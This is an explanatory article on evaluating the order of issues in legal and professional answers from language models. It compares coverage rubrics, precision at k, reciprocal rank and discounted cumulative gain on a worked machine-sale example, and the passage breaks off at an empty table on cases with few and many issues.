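# Scoring the order of issues in legal and professional answers: precision at k, reciprocal rank and discounted cumulative gain

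## Issue spotting and why the order of issues matters

Issue spotting means identifying the legal or professional questions that a set of facts raises. When a client describes a failed deal, a dismissal or a tax bill, the adviser works out which questions it raises and which the client should worry about first. Law schools and bar examiners test people on this skill, and developers of language models now test their systems on it too.

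Graders often mark an issue-spotting answer against a list of expected issues, regardless of where each issue appears in the answer. They can instead treat the answer as a ranked list, like a page of search results, and score it with the metrics search engineers use. Precision at k measures how many of the first k items are correct. Reciprocal rank depends on how far down the list the first correct item appears. Discounted cumulative gain adds up the value of all the correct items, reducing each one's value according to its position. The case for using these metrics on legal answers depends on how lawyers read and use those answers.

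### Issue spotting and IRAC

American law schools teach legal analysis as a sequence of four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks for language models, illustrates the steps with a company being sued in federal court. The company sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where it has its "principal place of business". The rule, from the Supreme Court case *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that this is the place where senior officers direct the company. The chief executive and the board work in California, so applying the rule leads to the conclusion that the principal place of business is California. A lawyer who missed the issue would have had no reason to look up *Hertz*.

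Sources define an issue differently. For Guha and colleagues, it can be a specific open question or an area of law that the facts touch. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese civil cases, defines it more narrowly as a point in dispute between the parties that a court must resolve to decide the case. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* (2025), which sets out the content of the new US bar exam from July 2026, also leans towards a narrower definition. Its first task is to identify the legal concepts that are likely to affect the outcome of a matter. On the narrower reading, issue spotting includes some selection, so a candidate who lists every doctrine the facts might raise has not done what the task asks.

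IRAC gives less help when a dispute raises several issues. *Why-Rac?* (Graham, 2015) collects two decades of complaints about the scheme from teachers of legal writing. One is that students must sort through all the possibly relevant facts and rules before they can state the issue, and IRAC has no step for that sorting. It has no step for ranking issues either. Its four steps run in order within a single issue, so a dispute with four issues needs four analyses, and IRAC doesn't specify which goes first, though some legal traditions impose a fixed order of their own.

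### How a coverage rubric scores an answer

A coverage rubric is a grading sheet that gives points for each expected issue an answer mentions, wherever it appears. It is a type of analytic rubric, which Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes as breaking the expected answer into criteria with points or levels attached. According to Nagl, legal benchmarks and teaching tools have converged since 2025 on one design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a judge model (a language model that matches or grades answers) checks the answer against it. Rubrics are attractive partly because human graders often disagree without one.

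In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of issues, each holding a party's argument and the court's conclusion on it. The model being tested receives the facts and the claim, predicts the court's ruling and explains its reasoning. It can earn ten points: five for the right ruling, three for reaching the right conclusions on the issues, and two for coverage. If the tree has N issues below the main claim, each one that the answer mentions earns 2/N points. With four issues, mentioning the one that settles the case earns half a point, the same as mentioning the most marginal one.

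There is a good reason to score which issues an answer covers. Suppose two answers correctly predict that a court will dismiss a claim against an insurer, but only one works through the policy's conditions, such as whether the death had an external cause. Lawyers will find that answer more useful, and a score based on the outcome alone would miss the difference. This argument applies whatever order the issues come in, however, so it doesn't justify scoring their order.

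Other rubrics attach weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, had legal experts write 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for 649 Chinese legal questions, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The raw score of an answer is

S = p₁·m₁ + p₂·m₂ + … + pₙ·mₙ

where pⱼ is the point value of criterion j, and mⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Take an answer and reverse its paragraphs. As long as the criteria concern the presence of an issue, every mⱼ stays as it was, and so does the sum. A weight can make the decisive issue (the issue on which the outcome or the client's next step most depends) worth ten times as much as a trivial one. It is still worth the same ten points in the first line and on the sixth page.

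Weights can also be negative, which lets a rubric penalize irrelevance to some extent. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for legal and financial questions, can deduct one to three points for an irrelevant tangent, compared with the eight to ten it awards for meeting a critically important criterion. Again, the deduction does not depend on where the tangent appears.

A rubric writer could add a criterion for order, such as "the answer opens with the decisive issue". Existing designs have room for this, since just under 5% of the criteria that Chen and colleagues collected fall under clarity and structure. But with a yes-or-no criterion, an answer that puts the decisive issue second loses as many points as one that puts it last, and an expert has to write a new criterion for each case.

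### The professional case for selecting and ordering

Scoring the order of issues matters only if lawyers care about that order. Their own literature suggests that they care a great deal, starting with its discussion of how many issues to raise.

In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a federal appeals court and held that an appointed lawyer need not argue every nonfrivolous point the client asks for. A New York jury had convicted Barnes of robbery and assault. His appointed lawyer on appeal, Michael Melinger, rejected most of the claims Barnes wanted to raise, wrote back with seven he was considering, and argued three. Chief Justice Burger's opinion noted that experienced advocates had long stressed winnowing out weaker arguments and concentrating on one central issue, or at most a few. It quoted Justice Robert Jackson: "Legal contentions, like the currency, depreciate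 through over-issue." Jackson reasoned that judges are open to the suggestion that a lower court made a mistake, but less so with each further mistake alleged, because a long list implies that counsel has little confidence in any one item. Burger added that a brief raising every arguable point risks burying the good ones in a "verbal mound".

The opinion may apply only partly to an issue-spotting answer, because it deals with what the Constitution requires of appointed counsel, and its practical reasons include page limits and oral arguments of as little as 15 minutes. An internal memo has no such limits, but its reader is busy, and guidance on memos is about as firm. In *10 Tips for Better Legal Writing*, Bryan Garner, the editor of *Black's Law Dictionary*, tells lawyers to put the question, the answer and the reason up front, and criticizes writers who save the conclusion for the end.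 Kotter (2026), in *Checklist for the Memorandum*, a handout from Georgetown's law school, places a brief answer ahead of the facts and the discussion, and says that answer should include only the facts on which the analysis depends. Columbia Law School's *Organizing a Legal Discussion* (2024) describes CRAC and CREAC, two alternatives to IRAC that begin with the conclusion, though it notes that they are more common in persuasive writing.

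A memo can put its answer first without putting the most important issue first, since it can open with a clear conclusion on a side issue. The two ideas are close, though, and in *Why do readers leave?* Garner explicitly moves from the first to the second. He objects to length only when the material is unranked, because the reader then has to do the writer's sorting. He judges a finished piece by whether the reader could afterwards rank the arguments as the writer would.

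All of this is testimony from experienced people, not measurement, and most of it concerns writing that has to persuade or advise someone. Nagl's report about graders is closer to evidence, but it supports the weaker claim that graders of law essays give more credit for the treatment of major issues than of minor ones. That is a reason to give major issues more weight in scoring, but it leaves open whether the same graders would also mark down an essay for reaching the major issue late.

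Selecting only some issues also carries serious risks. A lawyer who overlooks an issue that a competent colleague would have caught may face a malpractice claim, and the client may lose the point for good. In American criminal appeals, for example, a claim that counsel leaves out can be barred in later proceedings, which is known as procedural default. The majority in *Jones v. Barnes* expressly left open whether a lawyer's refusal to raise a claim that the client had asked for would excuse the default. Justice Blackmun, who agreed only with the result, thought that it must for constitutional claims, and that lawyers have an ethical duty to argue the nonfrivolous claims on which a client insists.

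The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a lawyer can spot an issue without pressing it. Melinger spotted seven claims, told his client about them in a letter, and briefed three. An issue-spotting answer is more like the letter than the brief, because its reader still has to decide what to pursue and cannot weigh an issue that nobody has mentioned. Garner advises lawyers who want to include every plausible ground for safety to keep what is necessary, preserve what later proceedings may need, and rank all of it. If that is right, a good answer is reasonably complete and well ordered, and its score should reflect both whether it omits issues and whether it places important ones too low.

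### A worked case, with precision, recall and F1

In an invented example, a manufacturer buys a machine for its factory, the machine fails, and the manufacturer wants to sue the seller. Experts have drawn up a reference list of the issues an answer should contain, with a grade of importance for each. The grade is the issue's gain, the number of points it is worth before any adjustment for its position.

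| Issue | Question it raises | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Does a clause in the contract limit what the seller has to pay? | 3 (decisive) |
| Breach of the quality term | Did the machine fall short of what the contract promised? | 2 |
| Misrepresentation | Did the seller make a false statement that led to the sale? | 1 |
| Late notice | Did the buyer report the defect too late? | 1 |

The cap is decisive because the buyer could prove a breach and still recover less than the lawsuit costs. Four issues is an ordinary number for a dispute like this. The 430 cases that Xie and colleagues annotated had about three issues on average and at most seven.

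Of the three answers, the focused one names only the cap and the breach. The buried answer names all four issues, but in the order misrepresentation, late notice, breach, cap. The padded answer lists all four in the ideal order, followed by eight irrelevant issues.

The standard way to compare two lists without regard to order uses precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items in the answer that match the reference list. Recall is the share of the reference list that the answer contains. Either is easy to push up alone, precision by naming one safe issue and recall by naming everything imaginable, so evaluators often combine them in F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

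F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. The formula reduces to 2m / (a + r), where m is the number of matches, a is the number of items in the answer and r is the number in the reference list. Xie and colleagues use a judge model to decide which issues match, then calculate F1 for their models' lists of issues in each case.

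| Answer | Items | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Buried | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/4 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 |
| Padded | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 4/4 = 1 | 8/16 = 0.50 |

The buried answer gets a perfect score on every measure, and would do so with its four issues in any of the 24 possible orders. A partner with two minutes before a client call would probably prefer the focused answer, or the first third of the padded one, but the focused answer ranks last on recall and the padded answer ranks last on F1. F1 at least penalizes the eight irrelevant issues, which don't affect recall.

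Recall and F1 also leave out the gains. An answer that named only misrepresentation and late notice would tie with the focused answer, with recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.67, although it omits both the cap and the breach. A coverage rubric that used the gains as points would separate the two, giving the focused answer 5 points out of 7 and the other answer 2. It would still give the buried answer all 7 points, the same score as if that answer had listed the cap first.

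## Precision at k and reciprocal rank

A score can only register that the buried answer leaves the cap until last if it takes account of position. Precision at k (P@k) does so in the simplest way, by ignoring everything after the first k items. A grader goes down the answer and marks each item 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If relᵢ is the mark for the item at position i, then

P@k = (rel₁ + rel₂ + … + relₖ) / k

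The number k is the cut-off. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, connects P@k to a reader who examines the first k items and then stops. P@k is the share of those items that are correct.

Reciprocal rank (RR) measures how soon the first correct item comes. If that item is at position r, then

RR = 1 / r

and RR is 0 if the answer contains no correct item. A correct item in first place gives 1, in second place 0.5, in third place 0.33 and in fourth place 0.25. The formula assumes a reader who goes down the list and stops at the first correct item. By then the reader has gone through r items and found one correct, so RR is also the precision of the list at the point where the reader stops. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of RR over a set of cases.

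Evaluators trace MRR to a question-answering track that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 1999 at TREC-8, its eighth Text Retrieval Conference. Systems in the track returned ranked lists of short answers. According to Voorhees, in *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Report*, it was the first large-scale evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. Fairly simple word matching worked when a response could be as long as a paragraph (250 bytes), but 50-byte responses needed more sophisticated processing. NIST's *Overview* of the track reports that the most accurate systems found a correct response for more than two thirds of the questions. RR adds how far down the list a user had to look, which that percentage doesn't show.

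Reciprocal rank suited the task because someone who asks a factual question usually needs the answer only once. A client's problem, however, raises several issues, and the adviser may need all of them.

P@k and RR can rank the same two lists in opposite orders, and so can P@k at two different cut-offs. Moffat compares two lists of five items, with two correct items in each. In the table, 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect.

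| List | P@1 | P@3 | P@4 | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The list that opens with a correct item scores higher than the other on P@1 and RR, lower on P@3, and the same on P@4. Moffat thinks neither list is better until someone specifies what the reader wants and how far they will read.

### Choosing what counts as correct

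Both formulas need a grader to decide which items are correct. In the machine case, the obvious rule counts an item as correct if it matches any of the four issues on the reference list. A stricter rule counts only the decisive issue, the liability cap.

| Answer | P@4, any listed issue | RR, any listed issue | P@1, cap only | RR, cap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buried | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
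| Padded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the broad rule, the buried answer scores 1 on both P@1 and RR because the first issue it raises, misrepresentation, is on the reference list. If only the cap counts as relevant, its RR falls to 0.25 and its P@1 to 0.

The choice of target decides which of the two answers can score higher, while the choice of formula affects only the size of the gap. Moffat gives two conditions under which one list is at least as good as another for any plausible reader who starts at the top. Either its item at every position is at least as relevant as the other list's, or the lists differ only in that it has more relevant items moved up and less relevant ones moved down. If empty positions count as 0, the focused answer becomes 1, 1, 0, 0 under the broad rule and the buried answer becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. Any metric consistent with Moffat's conditions must then score the buried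 answer at least as high as the focused one. With the cap as the only target, the lists become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, and the focused answer must score at least as high as the buried one.

An evaluator could also use an intermediate rule and count only the issues worth at least two points, which here are the cap and the breach. The first of these to appear in the buried answer is the breach, in third place, so its RR is 0.33 and its P@2 is 0. The other two answers get 1 on both. This rule is more forgiving than the cap-only rule when experts disagree about which of two major issues is decisive, but it gives the same RR to an answer that opens with the breach as to one that opens with the cap.

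With a single target, the cut-off matters a great deal. If only the cap counts, P@4 is 0.25 for all three answers, because each names the cap in the first four places and P@k ignores order within the cut-off. P@1 does separate them, because it is 1 when the answer opens with the decisive issue and 0 otherwise. Evaluators also call this measure success at rank 1. Averaged over many cases, it is the share of answers that put the decisive issue first, which a lawyer can understand without knowing about search engines.

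RR is also limited, because nothing after the first correct item affects it. The padded answer ties with the focused one despite its eight irrelevant issues. An answer consisting only of the words "liability cap" would tie with both, although it omits the breach that the whole claim depends on. An evaluator who wants reasonably complete answers therefore has to report recall alongside RR.

### Short lists and single targets

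The focused answer has a P@4 of 0.50, although both of its issues are correct, because the formula divides by k even when an answer has fewer than k items. The two empty positions count as errors, so the focused answer gets the same P@4 as one that names the cap and the breach and then adds two irrelevant issues. Filling the empty positions with guesses therefore cannot lower a model's P@4 and may raise it.

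Dividing by the number of items present, up to k, would raise the focused answer's score to 1, but it would also give a P@4 of 1 to an answer that named only late notice. Each convention has a drawback, and an evaluator should state which one applies, because the focused answer scores twice as high under the second.

The reference list can also be shorter than k. A perfect answer to a case with three issues, about the average in Xie and colleagues' data, has a P@5 of at most 0.60, so even a flawless model would have a poor-looking mean P@5 over such cases. One remedy is to set k for each case to the number of issues on its reference list. Precision and recall at k are then equal, because both divide the number of matches by the same total. But a reader looking at an answer doesn't know how many issues the experts listed, and Moffat regards this as a reason to avoid metrics that depend on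 that number.

Average precision is a common alternative that takes account of every correct item. The evaluator calculates precision at the position of each correct item, adds up the results and divides by the number of correct items on the reference list. Under the broad rule, the focused answer gets (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50, and the buried and padded answers get 1, so average precision does not penalise the buried answer. If there is only one correct item, at position r, average precision is the precision at that position, 1/r, which is also the reciprocal rank.

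Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) use this simplification in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*. They collected 922 conversations between tutors and students, each with one label from a tutor for the mistaken belief behind the student's error, such as confusing squaring with doubling. Language models then ranked the possible labels. With one correct label per conversation, average precision reduces to 1/r when that label is within the cut-off, and recall at k reduces to the share of conversations in which it appears in the first k places. The same would apply to a legal benchmark with one decisive issue per case, so its MRR and mean average precision would be equal.

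### The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks

Benchmarks report averages over many cases, but some researchers think averaging reciprocal ranks is a mistake. In *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, Fuhr (2017) puts it first in a list of ten practices that information retrieval (IR) researchers should give up.

The objection comes from a classification of measurement scales that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. On an ordinal scale, numbers express only an order. A patient who rates their pain at eight one day and four the next is in less pain, but not necessarily half as much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. By Stevens's rules, one can take the median of ordinal data, but a mean requires at least an interval scale.

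Fuhr argues that RR is only ordinal because its steps are unequal. Moving the first correct item from first to second place lowers RR by 0.5, but moving it from second to third lowers it by only 0.17. Going from a correct item in second place to none at all also lowers it by 0.5. He prefers to average the positions themselves, and gives an example in which this changes which system scores better. One system finds the first correct item at positions 1, 2 and 4, and another finds it at position 2 every time. The first system has the higher MRR, 0.58 against 0.50, but its mean position is worse, 2.33 against 2.

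The median position is 2 for both of Fuhr's systems, but the median can also conflict with MRR. Suppose two models each answer five legal cases, and a grader records the position of the decisive issue in each answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the decisive issue | 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| MRR | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median position | 3 | 2 |
| Mean position | 2.6 | 2 |
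| Success at rank 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

Model A has the higher MRR, and model B has the better median position. A is better for a partner who reads only the first item of each answer, because it puts the decisive issue first in two cases out of five and B never does. B is better for a partner who reads two items, because the decisive issue is always among its first two.

Which of two real models scores better can also depend on the metric. In Mitton and colleagues' tests, the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B was more precise near the top of the list than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with better average precision, recall at 3 and median position. Claude more often got the correct label into the first ten (recall at 10). It also did better on mean position and on normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which reduces credit more gently with position.

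Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr took the objection further in 2021. They proposed to "intervalize" metrics, which means sorting every score a metric can produce and spacing the scores evenly. With a cut-off of 4, the possible RR values of 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Model A's mean is then 0.60 and model B's is 0.75, so B now ranks above A, although the order of the positions from best to worst hasn't changed.

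Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr worry about this kind of reversal. Their 2022 paper, *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, explains that a statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, if every rescaling that the scale permits leaves it true or leaves it false. For example, if Paris is colder than Rome on average in Celsius, it is also colder in Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale permits any rescaling that preserves order, so if RR is ordinal, "model A has the higher mean" is not a meaningful statement.

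Even spacing also has problems. A correct item at position r scores (k + 1 − r) / k, which depends on the cut-off k. The buried answer, with the cap in fourth place, would score 0.25 with a cut-off of 4 and 0.70 with a cut-off of 10. Moffat's main complaint is that equal steps describe an implausible reader, for whom a drop from 99th to 100th place is as bad as a drop from first to second. Fuhr's mean position has the same equal steps, and it also needs a convention for answers that never mention the decisive issue.

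Moffat defends averaging with an analogy to salaries. A university has four ranks of professor, paid $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the pay gaps are uneven, but salaries can still be averaged, and multiplying the average by the number of professors gives the wage bill. Similarly, if a search company's users would pay one cent for a correct result in first place, half a cent in second and a third of a cent in third, the mean RR would be its average income per search in cents. On this view, any metric can be averaged if its values reflect what the results are worth to the reader. Sakai (2020), whom Moffat credits with an earlier version of this reply, asked why a user could never regard the drop from first to second place as equal to the drop from second place to no correct result.

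Ferrante and colleagues answer that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale, and that a good reason for choosing certain numbers doesn't make them one. They accept that, on their view, the salaries have no valid mean either. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) proves that, within its framework, only metrics with equally spaced values are interval scales. The proof does not settle the argument, because Moffat rejects the requirement that the available values be equally spaced. For instance, the first days of successive months are unevenly spaced, but one can still measure the time between them in seconds.

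He also points out a difficulty for his opponents when there is only one correct item. They accept that rank-biased precision is an interval scale when each position is worth half as much as the one before. With a single correct item, this metric gives 0.5 for first place, 0.25 for second and 0 for a miss, so the drop from first to second equals the drop from second to a miss. Fuhr objected to the same pattern in RR. Ferrante and colleagues reply that the scale should be constructed as if there were as many correct items as needed, just as a scale for length has to work for tall trees as well as short ones.

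The disagreement has affected peer review. In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023), Moffat reports that the organizers of ECIR 2023, a European conference on information retrieval, asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned averaging RR. Moffat calls RR "a relatively blunt instrument" but thinks researchers should be free to use it if they can justify the choice by how people read.

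The salary example makes the strict position hard to accept in full, because employers need to average pay. But Moffat allows averaging only on a condition that a legal benchmark can't take for granted. Averaging reciprocal ranks makes sense for legal answers if the decisive issue is worth twice as much to a lawyer when it comes first as when it comes second, and four times as much as when it comes fourth. Establishing that would require lawyers to compare answers that differ only in order, since studies of people searching the web can't establish it.

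Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by publishing the positions along with the mean. Both sides accept counts, and legal reference lists are short enough for a full count to fit in a few columns. Success at rank 1 is also safe on the strict view, because it has only two possible values and so only one step. For the two models above, a table of counts would show that A put the decisive issue first twice, third once and fourth twice, and that B put it second all five times. A law firm could then choose between them according to how far its partners read.

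## Discounted cumulative gain

Precision at k and reciprocal rank need a yes-or-no decision about each item, so an evaluator must either count every listed issue equally or count only the decisive one. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) avoids this choice by using a gain for each issue, taken from the reference list. The evaluator reduces each gain according to the issue's position in the answer, then adds up the results.

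*Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) set out the metric for search engines. It started from the observations that a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and that any document is worth less the further down the list it comes, because fewer people will get that far. Search evaluation at the time mostly ignored differences in relevance. At TREC, one sentence bearing on the request was enough to make a document relevant, so a system received the same credit for a marginal document as for an excellent one.

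### From gains to a discounted sum

Without any discount, the sum of the gains is the cumulative gain, the same total that a coverage rubric gives when it uses the gains as points. To bring in position, the evaluator divides each gain by a logarithm before adding. If gᵢ is the gain of the item at position i, and an irrelevant item has a gain of 0, then

DCG@k = g₁ / log₂(2) + g₂ / log₂(3) + … + gₖ / log₂(k + 1)

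The expression log₂(x) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give x, so log₂(2) is 1 and log₂(4) is 2. An item in first place therefore keeps its full gain, and an item in third place keeps half. Carterette's *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility* describes a family of metrics as sums of gains multiplied by discounts.

| Position | Divisor | Focused | Buried | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
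| 1 | 1.00 | 3 / 1.00 = 3.00 | 1 / 1.00 = 1.00 | 3 / 1.00 = 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 / 1.58 = 1.26 | 1 / 1.58 = 0.63 | 2 / 1.58 = 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | – | 2 / 2.00 = 1.00 | 1 / 2.00 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | – | 3 / 2.32 = 1.29 | 1 / 2.32 = 0.43 |
| 5 to 12 | 2.58 to 3.70 | – | – | 0 |
| DCG | | 4.26 | 3.92 | 5.19 |

The liability cap adds 3 points to an answer's score when it is listed first and 1.29 when it is listed fourth. Because of this difference, the buried answer scores lower than the focused one, even though the buried answer contains two more correct issues.

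Järvelin and Kekäläinen chose a logarithm because they thought dividing by the position, as reciprocal rank does, reduced the value of later documents too steeply for people who keep reading. With a logarithm to base 2, a document in position 1,024 keeps about a tenth of its value. Other curves are possible, and each reflects a different assumption about how far people read.

Adding the gains also assumes that the value of each item does not depend on which other items are in the list. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, include this among the conditions under which DCG would correctly estimate the reward that a recommender system earns from its users. Legal issues often violate this assumption. The cap matters because there is a breach to claim for, so a lawyer can do little with an answer that names the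 cap alone, yet that answer would still score the full 3 points.

### Dividing by the ideal

A DCG of 4.26 means little until one knows what the best possible answer would have scored. The evaluator therefore lists all the issues on the reference list in descending order of gain, calculates the DCG of that ideal list, and divides:

nDCG@k = DCG@k of the answer / DCG@k of the ideal list

The result, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), runs from 0 to 1 as long as no gain is negative. In the machine case, the ideal order is cap, breach, and then the two minor issues, and its DCG is 5.19.

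| Answer | Cumulative gain | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 5 | 4.26 | 0.82 |
| Buried | 7 | 3.92 | 0.76 |
| Padded | 7 | 5.19 | 1.00 |

The padded answer gets a perfect score because its eight irrelevant issues add nothing to the sum and come after all the relevant ones, so they don't lower any relevant issue's rank.

The other two scores are close, but they reflect different faults. The focused answer loses 0.18 for leaving out two minor issues, and the buried answer loses 0.24 purely for its order. The buried answer lists its issues from least to most valuable, so it has the lowest score that a complete answer without irrelevant issues can get in this case. All 24 orders of the four issues score between 0.76 and 1, so someone who sees an nDCG of 0.76 on a results page may mistake the worst order for a decent one.

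The ideal list has to come from the full reference list, as Järvelin and Kekäläinen stress, but evaluators sometimes sort only the items that the system returned. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough (2007), in *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction*, asked 26 people to run four Google searches each, grade the first ten pages and say how satisfied they were. Satisfaction with the ranking correlated at 0.79 with cumulative gain and 0.69 with DCG, but only 0.26 with nDCG. The ideal list in that study contained only the ten pages each person had graded, so a list of uniformly marginal pages and a list of uniformly excellent ones would both have an nDCG of 1. In the machine case, the same shortcut would give a perfect score to an answer that named only late notice, although that answer scores 0.19 against the full reference list.

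The cut-off applies to both the answer and the ideal list, and it changes the scores considerably when it is smaller than the number of issues in the reference list.

| Cut-off | Focused | Buried | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| k = 2 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| k = 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| k = 4 or more | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

At k = 2 the focused answer gets a perfect score, because the ideal list at that length also contains only the cap and the breach. A short cut-off lowers the penalty for omitting issues and raises the penalty for placing the cap low in the list. Unlike precision at k, nDCG doesn't fall when the cut-off exceeds the number of listed issues, so an evaluator can use k = 10 for every case without marking down a perfect answer to a case with few issues.

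### The original discount and the current one

Järvelin and Kekäläinen's published formula differs slightly from the one above. They divided by the logarithm of the position itself, to a base b chosen by the evaluator, with base 2 for an impatient reader and base 10 for a persistent one. The discount began only at position b, because before that point the logarithm is less than 1 and dividing by it would raise an item's value. The formula in the research note *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) lacks this exception, so with base 10 it would more than triple the value of the second item.

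In *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, Sakai says the version of DCG that uses log(position + 1) is probably the most widely used. He advises against the original version because it applies no discount up to position b, where b is the base of the logarithm. With base 10, a relevant document in tenth place counts as much as one in first. In the log(position + 1) version, the discount starts at the second position, and the base doesn't affect nDCG because changing it multiplies the answer's DCG and the ideal DCG by the same number.

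The old formula gives the top places equal weight, which was tolerable for web search, with its hundreds of results, but would make it unsuitable for legal answers. None of the cases that Xie and colleagues annotated had more than seven issues, so with base 10 a complete answer without irrelevant issues would not be discounted at all, and even the buried answer would get an nDCG of 1. Base 2 gives the first two places equal weight, so an answer that put the breach first and the cap second would also get 1, whereas the current formula gives it 0.93. A benchmark that cites Järvelin and Kekäläinen should therefore also print the formula it used.

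### Plain and exponential gains

So far the gain has been the expert's grade itself. A common alternative is

gain = 2^grade − 1

which turns grades of 1, 2 and 3 into gains of 1, 3 and 7. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, used it to evaluate a web search engine. Their grades ran from 1 for a poor match to 5 for an excellent one, so one excellent page was worth 31 poor ones in the same position.

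With exponential gains, the ideal DCG in the machine case rises to 9.82. The focused answer goes up from 0.82 to 0.91, and the buried answer goes down from 0.76 to 0.63. The discount is the same as before. What an answer loses when two issues change places is

(difference between their gains) × (difference between the discount factors of their positions)

where the discount factor is 1 divided by the logarithm. Swapping the cap in first place with a minor issue in fourth costs 2 × 0.57 = 1.14 points with plain gains and 6 × 0.57 = 3.42 with exponential ones. As a share of the ideal, that is 0.22 and 0.35. An evaluator who thinks nDCG too lenient towards buried issues can therefore steepen the gains and leave the discount alone.

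Järvelin and Kekäläinen tried a wider range, from equal gains for all relevant documents to gains of 1, 10 and 100. These gains produce the following scores in the machine case.

| Gains for minor issue, breach, cap | Focused | Buried |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 3 (plain) | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 1, 3, 7 (exponential) | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

If all issues have equal gains, the discount doesn't penalize a complete answer for bad ordering, because swapping two issues of equal value doesn't change the score. The focused answer's lead under plain gains is also sensitive to the grades. If the experts had given the cap 2.3 points instead of 3 and left the other grades unchanged, the buried answer would have scored higher.

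*Learning the Gain Values and Discount Factors of DCG* (Zhou, Zha and colleagues, 2012) showed that the choice of gains can change which of two rankings has the higher DCG when there are three or more grades, even if everyone agrees on the order of the grades. This cannot happen with only two grades, relevant and irrelevant. Suppose one answer to the machine case names only the cap, which is the decisive issue, and another misses the cap but gives the other three issues in the right order. With plain gains, the answer that misses the cap scores higher, 0.60 to 0.58, but with exponential gains it scores lower, 0.42 to 0.71. A benchmark could therefore reward or punish missing the decisive issue depending on a formula that few of its readers will look up.

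The effect also shows up with real systems. Järvelin and Kekäläinen scored five search systems on 20 topics. With equal gains, system A led system C on average nDCG by 0.292 to 0.287. With gains of 1, 10 and 100, C led by 0.236 to 0.211, though neither gap was statistically significant. They call the choice of gain values "inherently quite arbitrary", but point out that treating all relevant documents as equal is also arbitrary, and harder to defend. They advise running the evaluation with several sets of gains, from flat to steep, to see whether the conclusions hold.

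Research on users doesn't settle which set of gains is right. Urbano and Marrero (2015), in *How do Gain and Discount Functions Affect the Correlation*, compared 36 combinations of gain and discount in a large user study and found that linear gains with a constant discount matched satisfaction best. That is some evidence against exponential gains. But with a constant discount, position makes no difference within the cut-off, so anyone who uses the study to choose gains and still discounts by position has to explain why its finding on discounts doesn't apply to lawyers.

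Zhou and colleagues propose learning the gains and discounts from people's choices. The evaluator asks people which of two rankings is better, for many pairs, and looks for values that reproduce their answers. In their simulations, about 200 pairs were enough to predict nearly 95% of new choices, although errors in the choices made the predictions worse. Pairs that include the ideal order don't help, because it beats any other order of the same issues whatever the gains, so a lawyer's choice of it doesn't show how much the cap is worth. The experts would have to compare flawed answers with each other, such as the focused answer and the buried one.

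### Cases with few issues and cases with many

Normalization gives every case the same maximum score, but how much a given mistake lowers the score then depends on the number of issues in the case. For example, one case might have two issues and another seven, each with a decisive issue worth 3 points and the rest worth 1 point apiece. The ideal DCG would be 3.63 for the first case and 5.64 for the second.

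| Mistake | DCG lost, two issues | DCG lost, seven issues | nDCG, two issues | nDCG, seven issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
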